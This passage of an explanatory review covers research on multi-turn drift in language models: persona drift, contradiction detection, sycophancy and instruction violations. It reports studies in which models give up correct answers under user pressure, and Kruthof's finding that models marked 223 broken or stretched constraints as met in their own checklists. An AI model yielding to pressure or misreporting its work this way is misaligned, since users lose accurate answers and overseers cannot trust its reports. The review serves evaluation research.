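Other results support the idea better. Models returned to similar regions when the researchers repeated debates, and their conversations also moved apart when neither side had an assigned position. A judge also found differences in manner. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself more than the other models did, averaging 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for the next highest.

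When different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Haiku moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

In any test with a simulated user, the model playing the user may influence the tested model. If Haiku plays a shop's customer, for example, a tested model playing the clerk may start to remark on how the conversation is going, and an evaluator could mistake Haiku's influence for a weakness of the tested model. Repeating the test with a different model as the customer would help show whether Haiku caused the remarks.

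### The same manners with different goals

A model playing a clerk can stay courteous while starting to push customers towards the most expensive coat, and a judge that looks only for formal language would still give every reply full marks. Abdulhai and colleagues found that their question score often disagreed with the other two scores in casual conversation. They take this as a sign that a character's lines can fit together on the surface while its beliefs change.

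Ko and Geiping found a similar gap between wording and opinion. After each turn, they asked each debating model to rate its own position. The embeddings of Grok 4.1's replies on the two sides became similar, while its self-ratings stayed apart. By contrast, GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Neither embeddings nor self-ratings alone would have described both cases.

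Evaluators therefore need to score manner, beliefs and goals separately. To test the clerk's goals, they could introduce a customer who would be better off with the cheaper coat, early in some conversations and late in others, and record which coat the clerk recommends. Contradictions about facts, such as the return period, need their own tests.

### Do reminders stop the drift?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators and operators can keep a persona stable by reminding the model of it. The experiment, from September 2026, again used personas of students with ADHD symptoms, either strong or moderate. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played these students in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages (14 turns) each. After every two turns, four judges who didn't know the persona rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms,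 for a total of 0 to 54 points.

The researchers compared three kinds of reminder: the full persona description, two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, and a tailored instruction to show particular symptoms more or less, which another model wrote after comparing the latest ratings with the first ones. Reminders came either after the second, fourth and sixth ratings or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. The researchers removed each reminder from the history after one reply.

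| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Change per rating after the second | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Full description | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Two sentences | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Full description | when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Two sentences | when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
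| Tailored instruction | when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The full description worked somewhat better than the two sentences. Waiting for the score to move before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five reminders instead of three.

The 87% applies only to the period after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points over the whole conversation, including roughly 8 before that period. The tailored instruction reduced the overall fall by 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7.

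The steep early fall may not be drift. A student asked about school for the first time has good reason to mention several problems at once, and less reason to repeat them later. The tailored instruction then told the model to return to its first ratings. It also used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so it may have led the model to mention them without making the student more believable. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that a stable persona isn't necessarily accurate.

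The benefit of a single reminder was also brief. On the fixed schedule with the full description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when there was a reminder in between, and fell by an average of 5.2 points when there wasn't. The 5.2-point average includes the steep early fall, so it exaggerates the contrast. In a separate set of conversations, giving the full description five times instead of three made little difference to the overall decline.

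## How are self-contradictions and broken factual commitments detected?

Two replies contradict each other if they make claims about the same thing that cannot both be true. If the online shop's assistant gives the return period as 30 days in turn 3 and as 14 days in turn 24, an evaluator can tell that at least one reply is wrong without knowing the shop's terms. But a commitment holds only until the model withdraws it, and models change their answers for both good and bad reasons, so the evaluator also has to work out why the answer changed.

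### Why did the answer change?

| Kind of change | Example | Is the change a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The assistant gives 30 days, then 14 days, without comment | yes |
| Correction | It explains that 30 days was a mistake and the terms give 14 | no, though the first answer was |
| New evidence | The customer mentions buying the coat at the outlet, where the limit is 14 days | no |
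| Requested revision | The customer changes an order from medium to large, and the assistant now lists a large | no |
| Yielding to pressure | The customer insists on 60 days without giving a reason, and the assistant agrees | yes |

The judge in *AbductionBench* (2026) checks for contradictions within a model's reasoning. It marks a step only if a later step conflicts with it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. Adding detail doesn't count, so an assistant that gives a 30-day return window can later add that the item must be unworn. This rule avoids marking corrections as contradictions, but it would also miss an assistant that apologises and agrees when a customer insists the window is 60 days. To tell whether the assistant corrected a mistake or just gave in, an evaluator has to check whether the customer offered any evidence and whether the new answer is right.

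Some changes in a model's claims are borderline contradictions. For *RankJudge*, Tang and colleagues planted subtle contradictions, for example by changing a "primary factor" to "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be true, but a customer who hears that wool is the main reason for a coat's price, and later that it is one of several, may feel misled. Evaluators need to decide in advance whether such changes count as contradictions. They also need to record when the model made each claim, because a coat can be in stock in turn 3 and sold out by turn 24.

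### Classifying pairs of statements

A common method is natural language inference, in which a classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers have applied this method to dialogue since at least 2019, when Dialogue NLI paired lines of conversation with persona descriptions, according to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026).

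Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *D-SMART*, compare each reply with the conversation before it. If $P_E$ is the probability of entailment and $P_C$ that of contradiction, the consistency score of the reply in turn $i$ is

$$CS_i = \frac{(P_{E,i} - P_{C,i}) + 1}{2}$$

One measure is close to 1 for a reply that follows from the conversation and close to 0 for one that contradicts it. The other, the dialogue entailment rate, is the share of turns that a classifier labels as entailed.

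Neither measure isolates contradictions. Advice on washing wool neither follows from the price of a coat nor conflicts with it, so it scores about 0.5, the same as a reply that the classifier considers equally likely to be entailed or contradictory. GPT-4o's entailment rate was about 21%, but the other 79% of its replies were not necessarily inconsistent. D-SMART, a system that stores facts from the conversation and has the model consult them, raised the rate to 38.5%, though some of that gain may come from repeating earlier facts more often. To detect broken commitments, evaluators should instead report the share of replies labelled as contradictions.

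### Keeping a record of claims

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, build a record of what the assistant has claimed, one reply at a time:

1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims, using the earlier conversation to fill in what words like "it" refer to. "You can return it within 30 days" becomes "The customer can return the wool coat within 30 days".
2. The model checks each claim against the record and a reference text, such as the shop's terms.
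3. It sorts the claims it can't verify into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, subjective, and admissions of not knowing.
4. The software adds the verified and subjective claims to the record and moves on to the next reply.

The last step, which keeps only claims backed by evidence, can lose commitments. If the assistant promises to hold a coat until Friday but the shop's terms don't mention holds, the promise lacks evidence and never enters the record. To detect broken commitments, an evaluator should record every claim, the turn it appeared in, and its status.

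Lewis and colleagues tested the method on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier one by the same speaker. In the standard version, the model checks claims without seeing the conversation itself. A second version adds the full conversation, and a plain judge reads the conversation without building a record. The table shows how often each gave the right verdict, where guessing would score 50%:

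| Model | Record only | Record and conversation | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 81.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.6% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Adding the conversation raised accuracy by 5 to 32 points. With the record alone, GPT-5 found just 15% of the contradictions. Claims that seem to conflict can often be reconciled when read in isolation. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the assistant's brother is in the city in one claim and out of town in another. These could be two brothers, unless the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

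GPT-5 did best as a plain judge, scoring 3 points higher than with the full method, though with 500 dialogues that difference could be chance. Removing the claim record from the full method lowered GPT-5's score by only 1 point, compared with 11 for DeepSeek-V3. A claim record seems most useful when the judge is weak or when the evaluator wants to trace a verdict to particular sentences.

Accuracy is a better guide here than the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of contradictions found. Flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of 66.7. With Llama 3.1 8B, the plain judge had the highest F1, at 67.0 against 42.7 for the full method, but it also flagged about 219 of the 250 consistent dialogues.

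### Setting aside revised claims

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) stores claims in a graph, where a relation links a subject to an object, as in (coat, has return period, 30 days). A language model extracts the claims and labels each one. One label records whether several values can be true at once. For example, a coat can come in both blue and green, but it has only one return period. Another label separates statements from advice and hypotheticals.

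The software then uses fixed rules to compare new claims with earlier ones about the same subject. It checks for a negation in only one of the claims, then for opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", then for different numbers under similar relations, and finally for vaguer conflicts in meaning. In the paper's example, an assistant claims that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The software matches "metabolism" with "metabolic rate", finds a negation only in the second claim, and reports a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95. It also identifies the two claims so that a person can check the result.

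Before comparing anything, the software checks whether the user has asked for a change. In one example, a user changes a coffee brand's slogan from "Fueling your day" to "Relax and unwind". The software leaves the old slogan out of the comparison, so the assistant isn't penalised for using the new one.

However, the filter works only in the turn when the user asks for the change. As the algorithm is written, the old slogan is compared again in the next turn, so the assistant could be penalised for repeating the new one. The filter also checks only the user's message, so if the assistant itself corrects 30 days to 14, the rule for numbers could report the correction as a contradiction. A safer design would mark the old claim as withdrawn from the turn in which it is changed or corrected.

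Shil and Samui report that their scores for whole conversations on *MultiChallenge* have a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a GPT-4o judge given the full history. The evidence on contradictions is more limited, because it comes from six conversations designed to trigger particular rules. The breakfast example also shows that the vaguer rules can easily penalize a consistent answer. A new claim that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source conflicts with nothing, yet it gets a logic score of only 0.55. The paper describes this turn as a pass, although under its own rules any turn below 0.60 fails.

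### Checking claims with a logic solver

Some contradictions involve more than two claims. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer at different times that the coat arrived on 1 March, that the return period is 30 days from delivery, and that the last day for returns is 20 March. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three, so a method that compares pairs would miss the contradiction.

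Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, handle such cases by translating answers into logic. Their 390 test cases each consist of a set of facts and rules with about five related questions, on subjects such as scheduling and access control. For each question, a model answers whether a statement follows from the facts, contradicts them, or is undecided. The first kind of answer adds the statement to a list of commitments, the second adds its negation, and the third adds nothing. If $F$ stands for the given facts and $\psi_i$ for the commitment from answer $i$, the model's position after $t$ answers is

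$$B_t = F \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \psi_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge \psi_t$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". A solver, a program that searches for a way to make every part true, checks $B_t$ after each answer. If there is no such way, it returns a set of commitments that can't all hold, which shows where the conflict lies. The model can then revise its latest answer or, if necessary, an earlier one.

When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question separately, it was right 80% of the time, but its answers to a whole set of questions were consistent with each other in only 56% of cases. With checks and repairs, the answers were consistent in 94% of cases and right 85% of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong.

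The solver's verdict is reliable only if the translation is correct. In a manual check, 91% to 95% of the translations were correct, depending on the type of case. If 93% are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that ten translations are all correct is $0.93^{10}$, or 48%. Everyday conversation is also harder to translate than the test cases, which came with precise facts and a fixed set of answers. Once $B_t$ is inconsistent, adding claims can't make it consistent again, so an evaluator has to remove one of the conflicting claims before counting later contradictions.

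### Why raw counts rise with length

A conversation with $n$ claims has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of claims, which is 45 pairs for ten claims and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs. For a model that never contradicts itself, it would report about 50 contradictions in a hundred-claim conversation and usually none or one in a ten-claim conversation. An evaluator who plotted these counts against conversation length would see a steep but false decline in consistency.

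The right denominator depends on what is being counted. The table compares those false reports with real contradictions by a model in which one claim in 50 conflicts with an earlier one, however long the conversation is:

| | 10 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 0.45 | 49.5 |
| False reports per claim | 0.045 | 0.495 |
| False reports per pair | 1% | 1% |
| Real contradictions | 0.2 | 2 |
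| Real contradictions per claim | 2% | 2% |
| Real contradictions per pair | 0.44% | 0.04% |

Dividing by pairs corrects for the false reports, but it makes this unchanging model seem to become more consistent. An evaluator can avoid that error by dividing by claims or turns instead, but the false reports still grow. The evaluator should therefore estimate the number of false reports from pairs that people have labelled as consistent, subtract it from the total, and divide the remaining reports by the number of claims.

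Comparing fewer pairs also reduces false reports. If the hundred claims cover 20 subjects with five claims each, comparing only claims on the same subject leaves 200 pairs and about two false reports. To measure drift, the evaluator can also give the model the same number of opportunities to contradict itself at every conversation length. For example, the customer could ask about the return period again in turn 5 of some conversations and turn 40 of others. The contradiction rate is then the number of contradictions divided by the number of times the customer asked again.

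Even a good judge's flags are mostly wrong when contradictions are rare. As a plain judge in Lewis and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found 87% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 8% of the consistent dialogues. If it performed equally well on single replies, and 2% of the shop's replies contradicted an earlier one, it would flag about 95 of every 1,000 replies, and only about 17 of those flags would be correct. A person should check the flags before anyone reports them as failures.

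### When the user suggests another answer

Many broken commitments follow something the user wrote. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions. In turn 1, the model chose between the right answer and one wrong option. In each later turn, it was shown another wrong option and asked whether to keep its answer or switch. The score is the share of questions on which the model kept the right answer to the end. The "conversation tax" is how far this score falls below the model's accuracy when all the options appear in one message. On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.0% on average. The loss was less than 1 point for GPT-5.2, 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 17 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

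Three models account for most of the average loss on the licensing questions. Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B fell by 52 to 64 points, and all three ended at about 6%. Without them, the average loss is about 7.6 points. On the other two sets of questions, all three ended at about 13%. These scores are close to the chances of getting all heads in four coin tosses (6.3%) and in three (12.5%), so the models may have been choosing almost at random, perhaps because of a problem with the prompt or with how the software read their answers.

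The design also has no turn in which the user just repeats the question, so it can't show how many switches the suggestion caused.

A separate test gives better evidence on why models switch answers. The model first had to reject a wrong option by choosing "None of the above", and the user then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. On the licensing questions, GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of the right suggestions and 4% of the wrong ones, so its response clearly depended on their content. On a set of difficult clinical cases, GPT-4o accepted 94% of the right suggestions but also 53% of the wrong ones. The test needs both kinds of suggestion because a model that agrees with everything would seem open to correction if it were given only right suggestions, and easily swayed if it were given only wrong ones.

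In Tang, Wei and colleagues' *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user defends a false belief for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. One user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the lights detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. On 100 false beliefs, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 25% by turn 5 and 65% by turn 25, while the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 51% and 97%. These figures include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start, which *SPINE* also lists separately because the models had no correct answer to abandon.

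These totals count first failures, so they can only rise as a conversation gets longer. Of the beliefs that GPT-5.6 Terra was still correcting after turn 5, it accepted 27% in the next five turns. In each later set of five turns, it accepted only 11% to 17% of those remaining. Its risk of giving in therefore did not keep growing, though the remaining beliefs were probably the ones it was surest about.

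### Was it the pressure?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Small details of a test can change how much sycophancy it finds. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined the benchmark *SycEval*, which reported that models give in more often when users object before the model answers than when they object afterwards. But the mildest objection after an answer was only "I think you are wrong are you sure?", while the version before the answer also named an alternative.

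Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, in which the user objects after the answer and names an alternative. In their tests with small open models, naming an alternative increased the share of replies that gave that alternative by 14 to 50 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from how it was measured, since a model that gives in to an objection that names no alternative can switch to any other option. When both versions named an alternative, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, with the models giving in more often when the objection came after their answer.

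The position of a formatting instruction also mattered. When the instruction to reply with only a letter was in the original question instead of the objection, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions, so the researchers ran a test with free-form answers in which they moved a sentence without rewording it. In that test, the move made Llama 3.1 8B give in 5 points less often and didn't change Qwen3-4B's rate.

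The most direct control is to replay the same conversation without the objection. In the online shop example, the evaluator saves a conversation up to turn 23. In one version of turn 24, the customer writes, "I'm sure it was 60 days. How long do I have to return the coat?" In the other, the customer only asks the question. If the assistant abandons its earlier answer in 30% of 200 replays with the objection and 8% of 200 without it, the objection accounts for 22 percentage points.

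Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this control in about 760,000 replays with 11 models. If $r_i$ is the share of replays in which the model changes its answer to item $i$, the effect of an objection is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i,\text{objection}} - r_{i,\text{control}}\right)$$

Without the control, ordinary variation in answers would count as yielding. In part of the tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 26% of the time with no objection. Each version also needs many attempts. Gupta and colleagues used 20 per question, because a model that gives in 20% of the time may never appear to if the evaluator looks only at its most likely reply.

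The result also depends on which earlier answer is in the saved conversation. If a model answers "30 days" in nine fresh attempts out of ten, but the saved conversation contains the rare "14 days", it may go back to 30 days because that is its usual answer. When Huang and Zhang replayed such unusual answers, an objection made most models much more likely to return to their usual one, almost regardless of the objection's content. Evaluators should therefore replay the model's usual answer or report the unusual ones separately.

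Gupta and colleagues added a sentence that neither objected nor gave an instruction, such as a remark about looking at the question again that evening, to rule out the effect of extra text. Huang and Zhang asked models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, to check for a bias towards "no". A model that answers "no" to both questions hasn't given a consistent verdict. Objections made models more likely to answer "no".

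The wording of a user's objection can change which model looks weakest. On moral questions, a user who confidently stated the opposite view changed GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 13. When the user only expressed doubt, their answers changed by 5 and 22 points, respectively. Evaluators should therefore test both kinds of objection and report the results separately.

The model must also have been able to answer the question correctly to begin with. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model still answers correctly when the answer options are reordered, which removes many lucky guesses. An evaluator can then count every later wrong answer as a change from right to wrong. If the test also includes questions the model first got wrong, the evaluator should count corrections separately from changes to wrong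 answers. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, one model recalculated after an objection and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

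## Do models forget an instruction, or remember it and break it anyway?

In turn 24 of a conversation, an online shop's assistant writes "The coat costs 89 euros", although the system prompt requires prices to have a euro sign and two decimals. If the logged input still contained the rule, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may not have retrieved the rule while it was writing. It may have retrieved the rule but given more weight to recent text, such as messages from a customer who keeps writing "89 euros". Or it may have copied a mistake it had already made in turn 15.

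These explanations can overlap, but they predict different results when an evaluator changes the conversation. The table also includes the case in which the rule is missing from the input:

| Explanation | Can the model state the rule when asked? | What should restore compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is missing from the input | no | putting the rule back |
| The model doesn't retrieve the rule while writing | possibly, because the question points to it | repeating the rule near the reply |
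| Recent text outweighs the rule | yes | removing the competing text |
| The model copies its own violations | yes | correcting the earlier replies |

Copying can't explain the first violation, so something else has to start the pattern.

### The restatement test

The simplest way to test for forgetting is to wait until the model breaks a rule and then ask it to state the rule. Like questions about a persona, this question should be asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because answering it can change how the model behaves afterwards. In *CHARM* (2026), a role-playing benchmark, GPT-4o stayed within its character's limits substantially more often when it had just answered a question about those limits in the same conversation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was respecting the limits or only staying consistent with the "No" it had just given.

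Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, used separate copies to classify the failures of seven models. They classified 88.6% of failures as cases where the model could still recall the constraint but had stopped applying it, and the rest as forgetting. Excluding one especially unreliable model lowered the share only to 84.4%. The gap between recall and compliance also appeared in tests of up to 50 turns.

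### Seven models revise a research proposal

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, built the most detailed restatement test. The user gives a model a brief for a scientific study, with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget, and three to five forbidden approaches. The model then writes a proposal under one of four conditions:

- It writes a single proposal.
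- It works on the proposal for six turns while the user only writes "Continue."
- It revises the proposal for six turns under pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".
- It faces the same pressure, but has to reflect on the brief at two checkpoints, after turns 2 and 4.

Seven models each worked on 38 briefs, usually twice per condition. This produced 2,146 runs. Kruthof removed 30 left over from a pilot and analysed the remaining 2,116. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the brief's objective, constraints and forbidden approaches in a separate copy.

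A run counts as "knows but violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate but the final proposal stretched or broke at least one hard constraint. Two judges scored the proposals written under pressure:

| Model | Knows but violates, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Knows but violates, GPT-5.4 as judge | Share of constraints not met, Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
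| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The rates range from 8% to 99%, but the lowest and highest come from different judges. GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate under both judges, while the model with the highest rate depends on the judge.

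Most of the failures were also mild. When Opus was the judge, 91% of the runs that counted as violations had only stretched a constraint. The last column conflicts with the first because Opus was harsher in its overall scores than in its verdicts on individual constraints. No brief has more than eight hard constraints, so if 76.3% of Flash Lite's proposals failed at least one, the model must have failed at least 9.5% of all the hard constraints. When Opus checked them one by one, it found that the model had failed only 7.6%.

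People reading the proposals from 109 runs still found that the share with an outright violation rose from 7.7% for single proposals to 36.6% after pressure.

The pressure mattered more than the number of turns. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence was about a third of a point lower after six turns of pressure than after six turns with "Continue." Opus also scored two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Flash Lite, turn by turn. GPT-5.4's adherence didn't fall under pressure, but the share of Flash Lite's proposals with a violation rose from 42% in turn 1 to 79% in turn 2 and 87% in turn 5. Neither model showed such a jump with "Continue."

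The 42% in turn 1 can't be drift, because the conversation had barely begun. In a small follow-up with programming tasks, Flash Lite broke a constraint in 19 of 20 single attempts and 16 of 20 conversations under pressure, so the conversation didn't cause its high rate there either.

These results fit the explanation that recent text influences a model more than the brief does, since a request for another component can conflict directly with the brief's budget. Kruthof doubts that a tendency to please the user is the only cause, because the same requests affected the models very differently. But this tendency may be stronger in some models than in others, so the variation is weak evidence that there is another cause.

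### What did the checkpoints change?

Violations remained after the models went back to the brief at the checkpoints, which suggests that they had not simply lost track of it. The share of runs with a violation fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen, but hardly changed for Llama (93% to 92%) or Flash Lite (76% to 72%) and stayed at 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Sonnet's rate fell from 99% to 87% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but a limit on reply length had cut off many of its final proposals. Among the complete proposals, violations fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20. So the checkpoints seem to have helped some models, though they still often broke constraints.

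In another version, GPT-5.4-mini named the constraints it considered broken after each of the first five turns. Only Flash Lite showed a clear drop in violations, of 26 points. The estimates for Sonnet, Llama and Qwen were too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

### What does a correct restatement rule out?

All 1,423 final restatements that weren't cut off passed the 80% threshold. The memory requirement therefore excluded almost nothing, and the "knows but violates" rate is in practice the share of proposals with a violation. Kruthof points out that the brief remained in the input, so the models only had to find it and copy it. The longest conversation filled 6.3% of the model's context window.

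A correct restatement shows that the rule is in the input and that the model can find it when asked, but not that the model used it when writing the reply. A question about price rules points directly to the instruction about euro signs, while a question about a coat may not, so the model could find the rule for the first question and miss it for the second.

The checklists the models wrote contain no sign that the models knew they were breaking a rule, although the phrase "knows but violates" also suggests this. The models had to end their final proposal with a list of constraints. The five commercial models' lists included 229 constraints that the proposals had stretched or broken, but the models marked 223 of these as met and none as broken. They may have interpreted the constraints more loosely than the judge, or filled in the list without checking the proposal.

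A stricter test would have the model state the rule and then immediately write the reply in the same copy. If the reply still broke the rule, failure to retrieve the rule would be a much less likely explanation. If the reply complied, this would show that restating the rule is enough to restore compliance, but not why the original reply went wrong.

### Does attention to the instruction fade?

Li and colleagues, who found that models strayed from their system prompts within eight exchanges, proposed that models pay less attention to the prompt as a conversation grows. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. To produce each new token, a component called an attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at step $t$, and the system prompt consists of the first $|s|$ tokens, the prompt's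 share of attention is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

The researchers tracked this share in 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B and plotted it for one attention head. It stayed almost level within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the drop were simple dilution, with attention spread evenly over all tokens, the share would be $|s|/t$ and would fall with every token, including those the model writes itself.

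They explain the pattern geometrically. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the system prompt's arrows lie within a narrow cone. In a simplified model, they prove that the tokens the model generates stay close to this cone, so the prompt's share of attention holds steady during a reply. The user's tokens can point in other directions and widen the cone, so the system prompt takes up a smaller part of it.

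The proof relies on strong assumptions. One of its results assumes that a user's tokens point in random directions, which isn't true of real messages. Under that assumption, about four times as many tokens as the model has dimensions are enough for the cone to fill the whole space. For LLaMA2-chat-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens, eight times as many as it can process. The argument makes attention decay plausible but doesn't show that it causes models to break instructions.

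### Giving the instruction more attention

Li and colleagues tested the idea with a correction called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the weights on the prompt's tokens by $\pi^k/\pi$ and the weights on all other tokens by $(1-\pi^k)/(1-\pi)$, so the total remains 1. The further the prompt's share has fallen, the more the correction multiplies it. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 25% doubles to 50%, while a share of 4% rises fivefold to 20%.

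They compared it with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers compared them at settings that caused the same loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

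Split-softmax kept the model to its instructions as well as the other methods or better. Guidance worked very well in the first exchange but lost much of its effect later. When split-softmax and repetition lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and worse later.

This is good evidence that attention affects compliance, but weaker evidence that fading attention causes the decline. Extra attention could also strengthen an instruction in turn 1, before anything has faded. Split-softmax's advantage over repetition came in the early exchanges, when there was the least decay to correct.

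*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tested this distinction more directly. It compared two ways of increasing attention to the instruction, a boost that grew with the length of the text and a constant boost with the same average strength. In multi-turn conversations, the growing boost tended to improve compliance, but no more than the constant one did. The benefit seems to come from the extra attention rather than from reversing the decay in attention.

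Other measurements by Xiang support the idea that later text dilutes a prompt's influence. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states. After $t$ tokens of that text, the difference between the states is roughly proportional to $t^{-a}$, where $a$ is between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers. If $a = 0.6$, making the text ten times longer reduces the difference to about a quarter of its size.

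These measurements cover models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of about 2,000 tokens, so they may not apply to frontier models. The text that followed the prompts was also unrelated to them, unlike in a real conversation. For example, a model told to answer in French produces French replies, which help keep the next reply in French even if the original instruction has little direct effect.

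Xiang also warns that attention weights can be misleading. Models often put a lot of weight on the first token of the input, although it carries little information, so a large share of attention on an instruction doesn't prove that the model is using it.

### What repairs reveal about causes

If repeating an instruction restores compliance, the instruction wasn't simply too hard for the model to follow. Several causes remain possible, because a repeated instruction is more recent, appears twice and signals that the user still cares about it. In some of Dongre and colleagues' tests, reminders lowered the level at which drift settled but didn't eliminate the drift.

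Another repair brings the instruction closer to the question by removing what lies between them. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, built a system that picks out lasting instructions and puts them at the front of every input. It then adds only the earlier exchanges that seem relevant to the current question, some of them with the model's reply in compressed form. They tested it with Mistral 7B on tasks in which an early instruction applies to all later replies:

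| What the model receives | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary full conversation | 5.76 |
| Instruction at the front, all earlier replies kept | 6.63 |
| Instruction at the front, all earlier replies removed | 7.89 |
| Instruction at the front, relevant exchanges only | 8.18 |
| Relevant exchanges only, no separate instruction | 1.95 |

The last row covers the case where software removes the instruction. A rule such as "Begin all your responses with the letter r" has little in common with a question about pottery, so a search for relevant exchanges tends to miss it.

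The second and third rows are more informative about causes. In both, the model has the instruction but complies better without its earlier replies, so those replies must do some harm. They may contain violations that the model copies, draw attention away from the instruction, or make the input longer. An evaluator could separate these causes by replacing the old replies with correct ones of the same length.

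In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a model broke an instruction even without a long history in its prompt. The user had asked for every response to begin with the letter "r", and in turn 4 asked for an email requesting donations. The system gave the model only the instruction and that request, but the reply began with "Subject:", probably because the model followed the usual format of an email instead of the rule. In turn 10, the user asked for a product description, and the reply correctly began with "Revel".

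*DIAL* (2026) applies an instruction even more persistently. A small added network reads the instruction separately from the conversation and adjusts the model's internal state at every token. The researchers tested it with Gemma 2 9B in ten-turn conversations, in which the model was supposed to express a concept, such as "Shakespeare", in its replies. Two judges scored how strongly it did so, from 0 to 2:

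| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Adjustment at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

Without any instruction, the score was 0.16, so by turn 10 the written instruction had almost no effect. The steep drop in turn 2 may have a cause other than forgetting, because the instruction was in the first user message and a model could reasonably take it to apply only to the first reply. When the user repeated the instruction in every message, the score in turn 10 was 1.27 without the adjustment and 1.62 with it.

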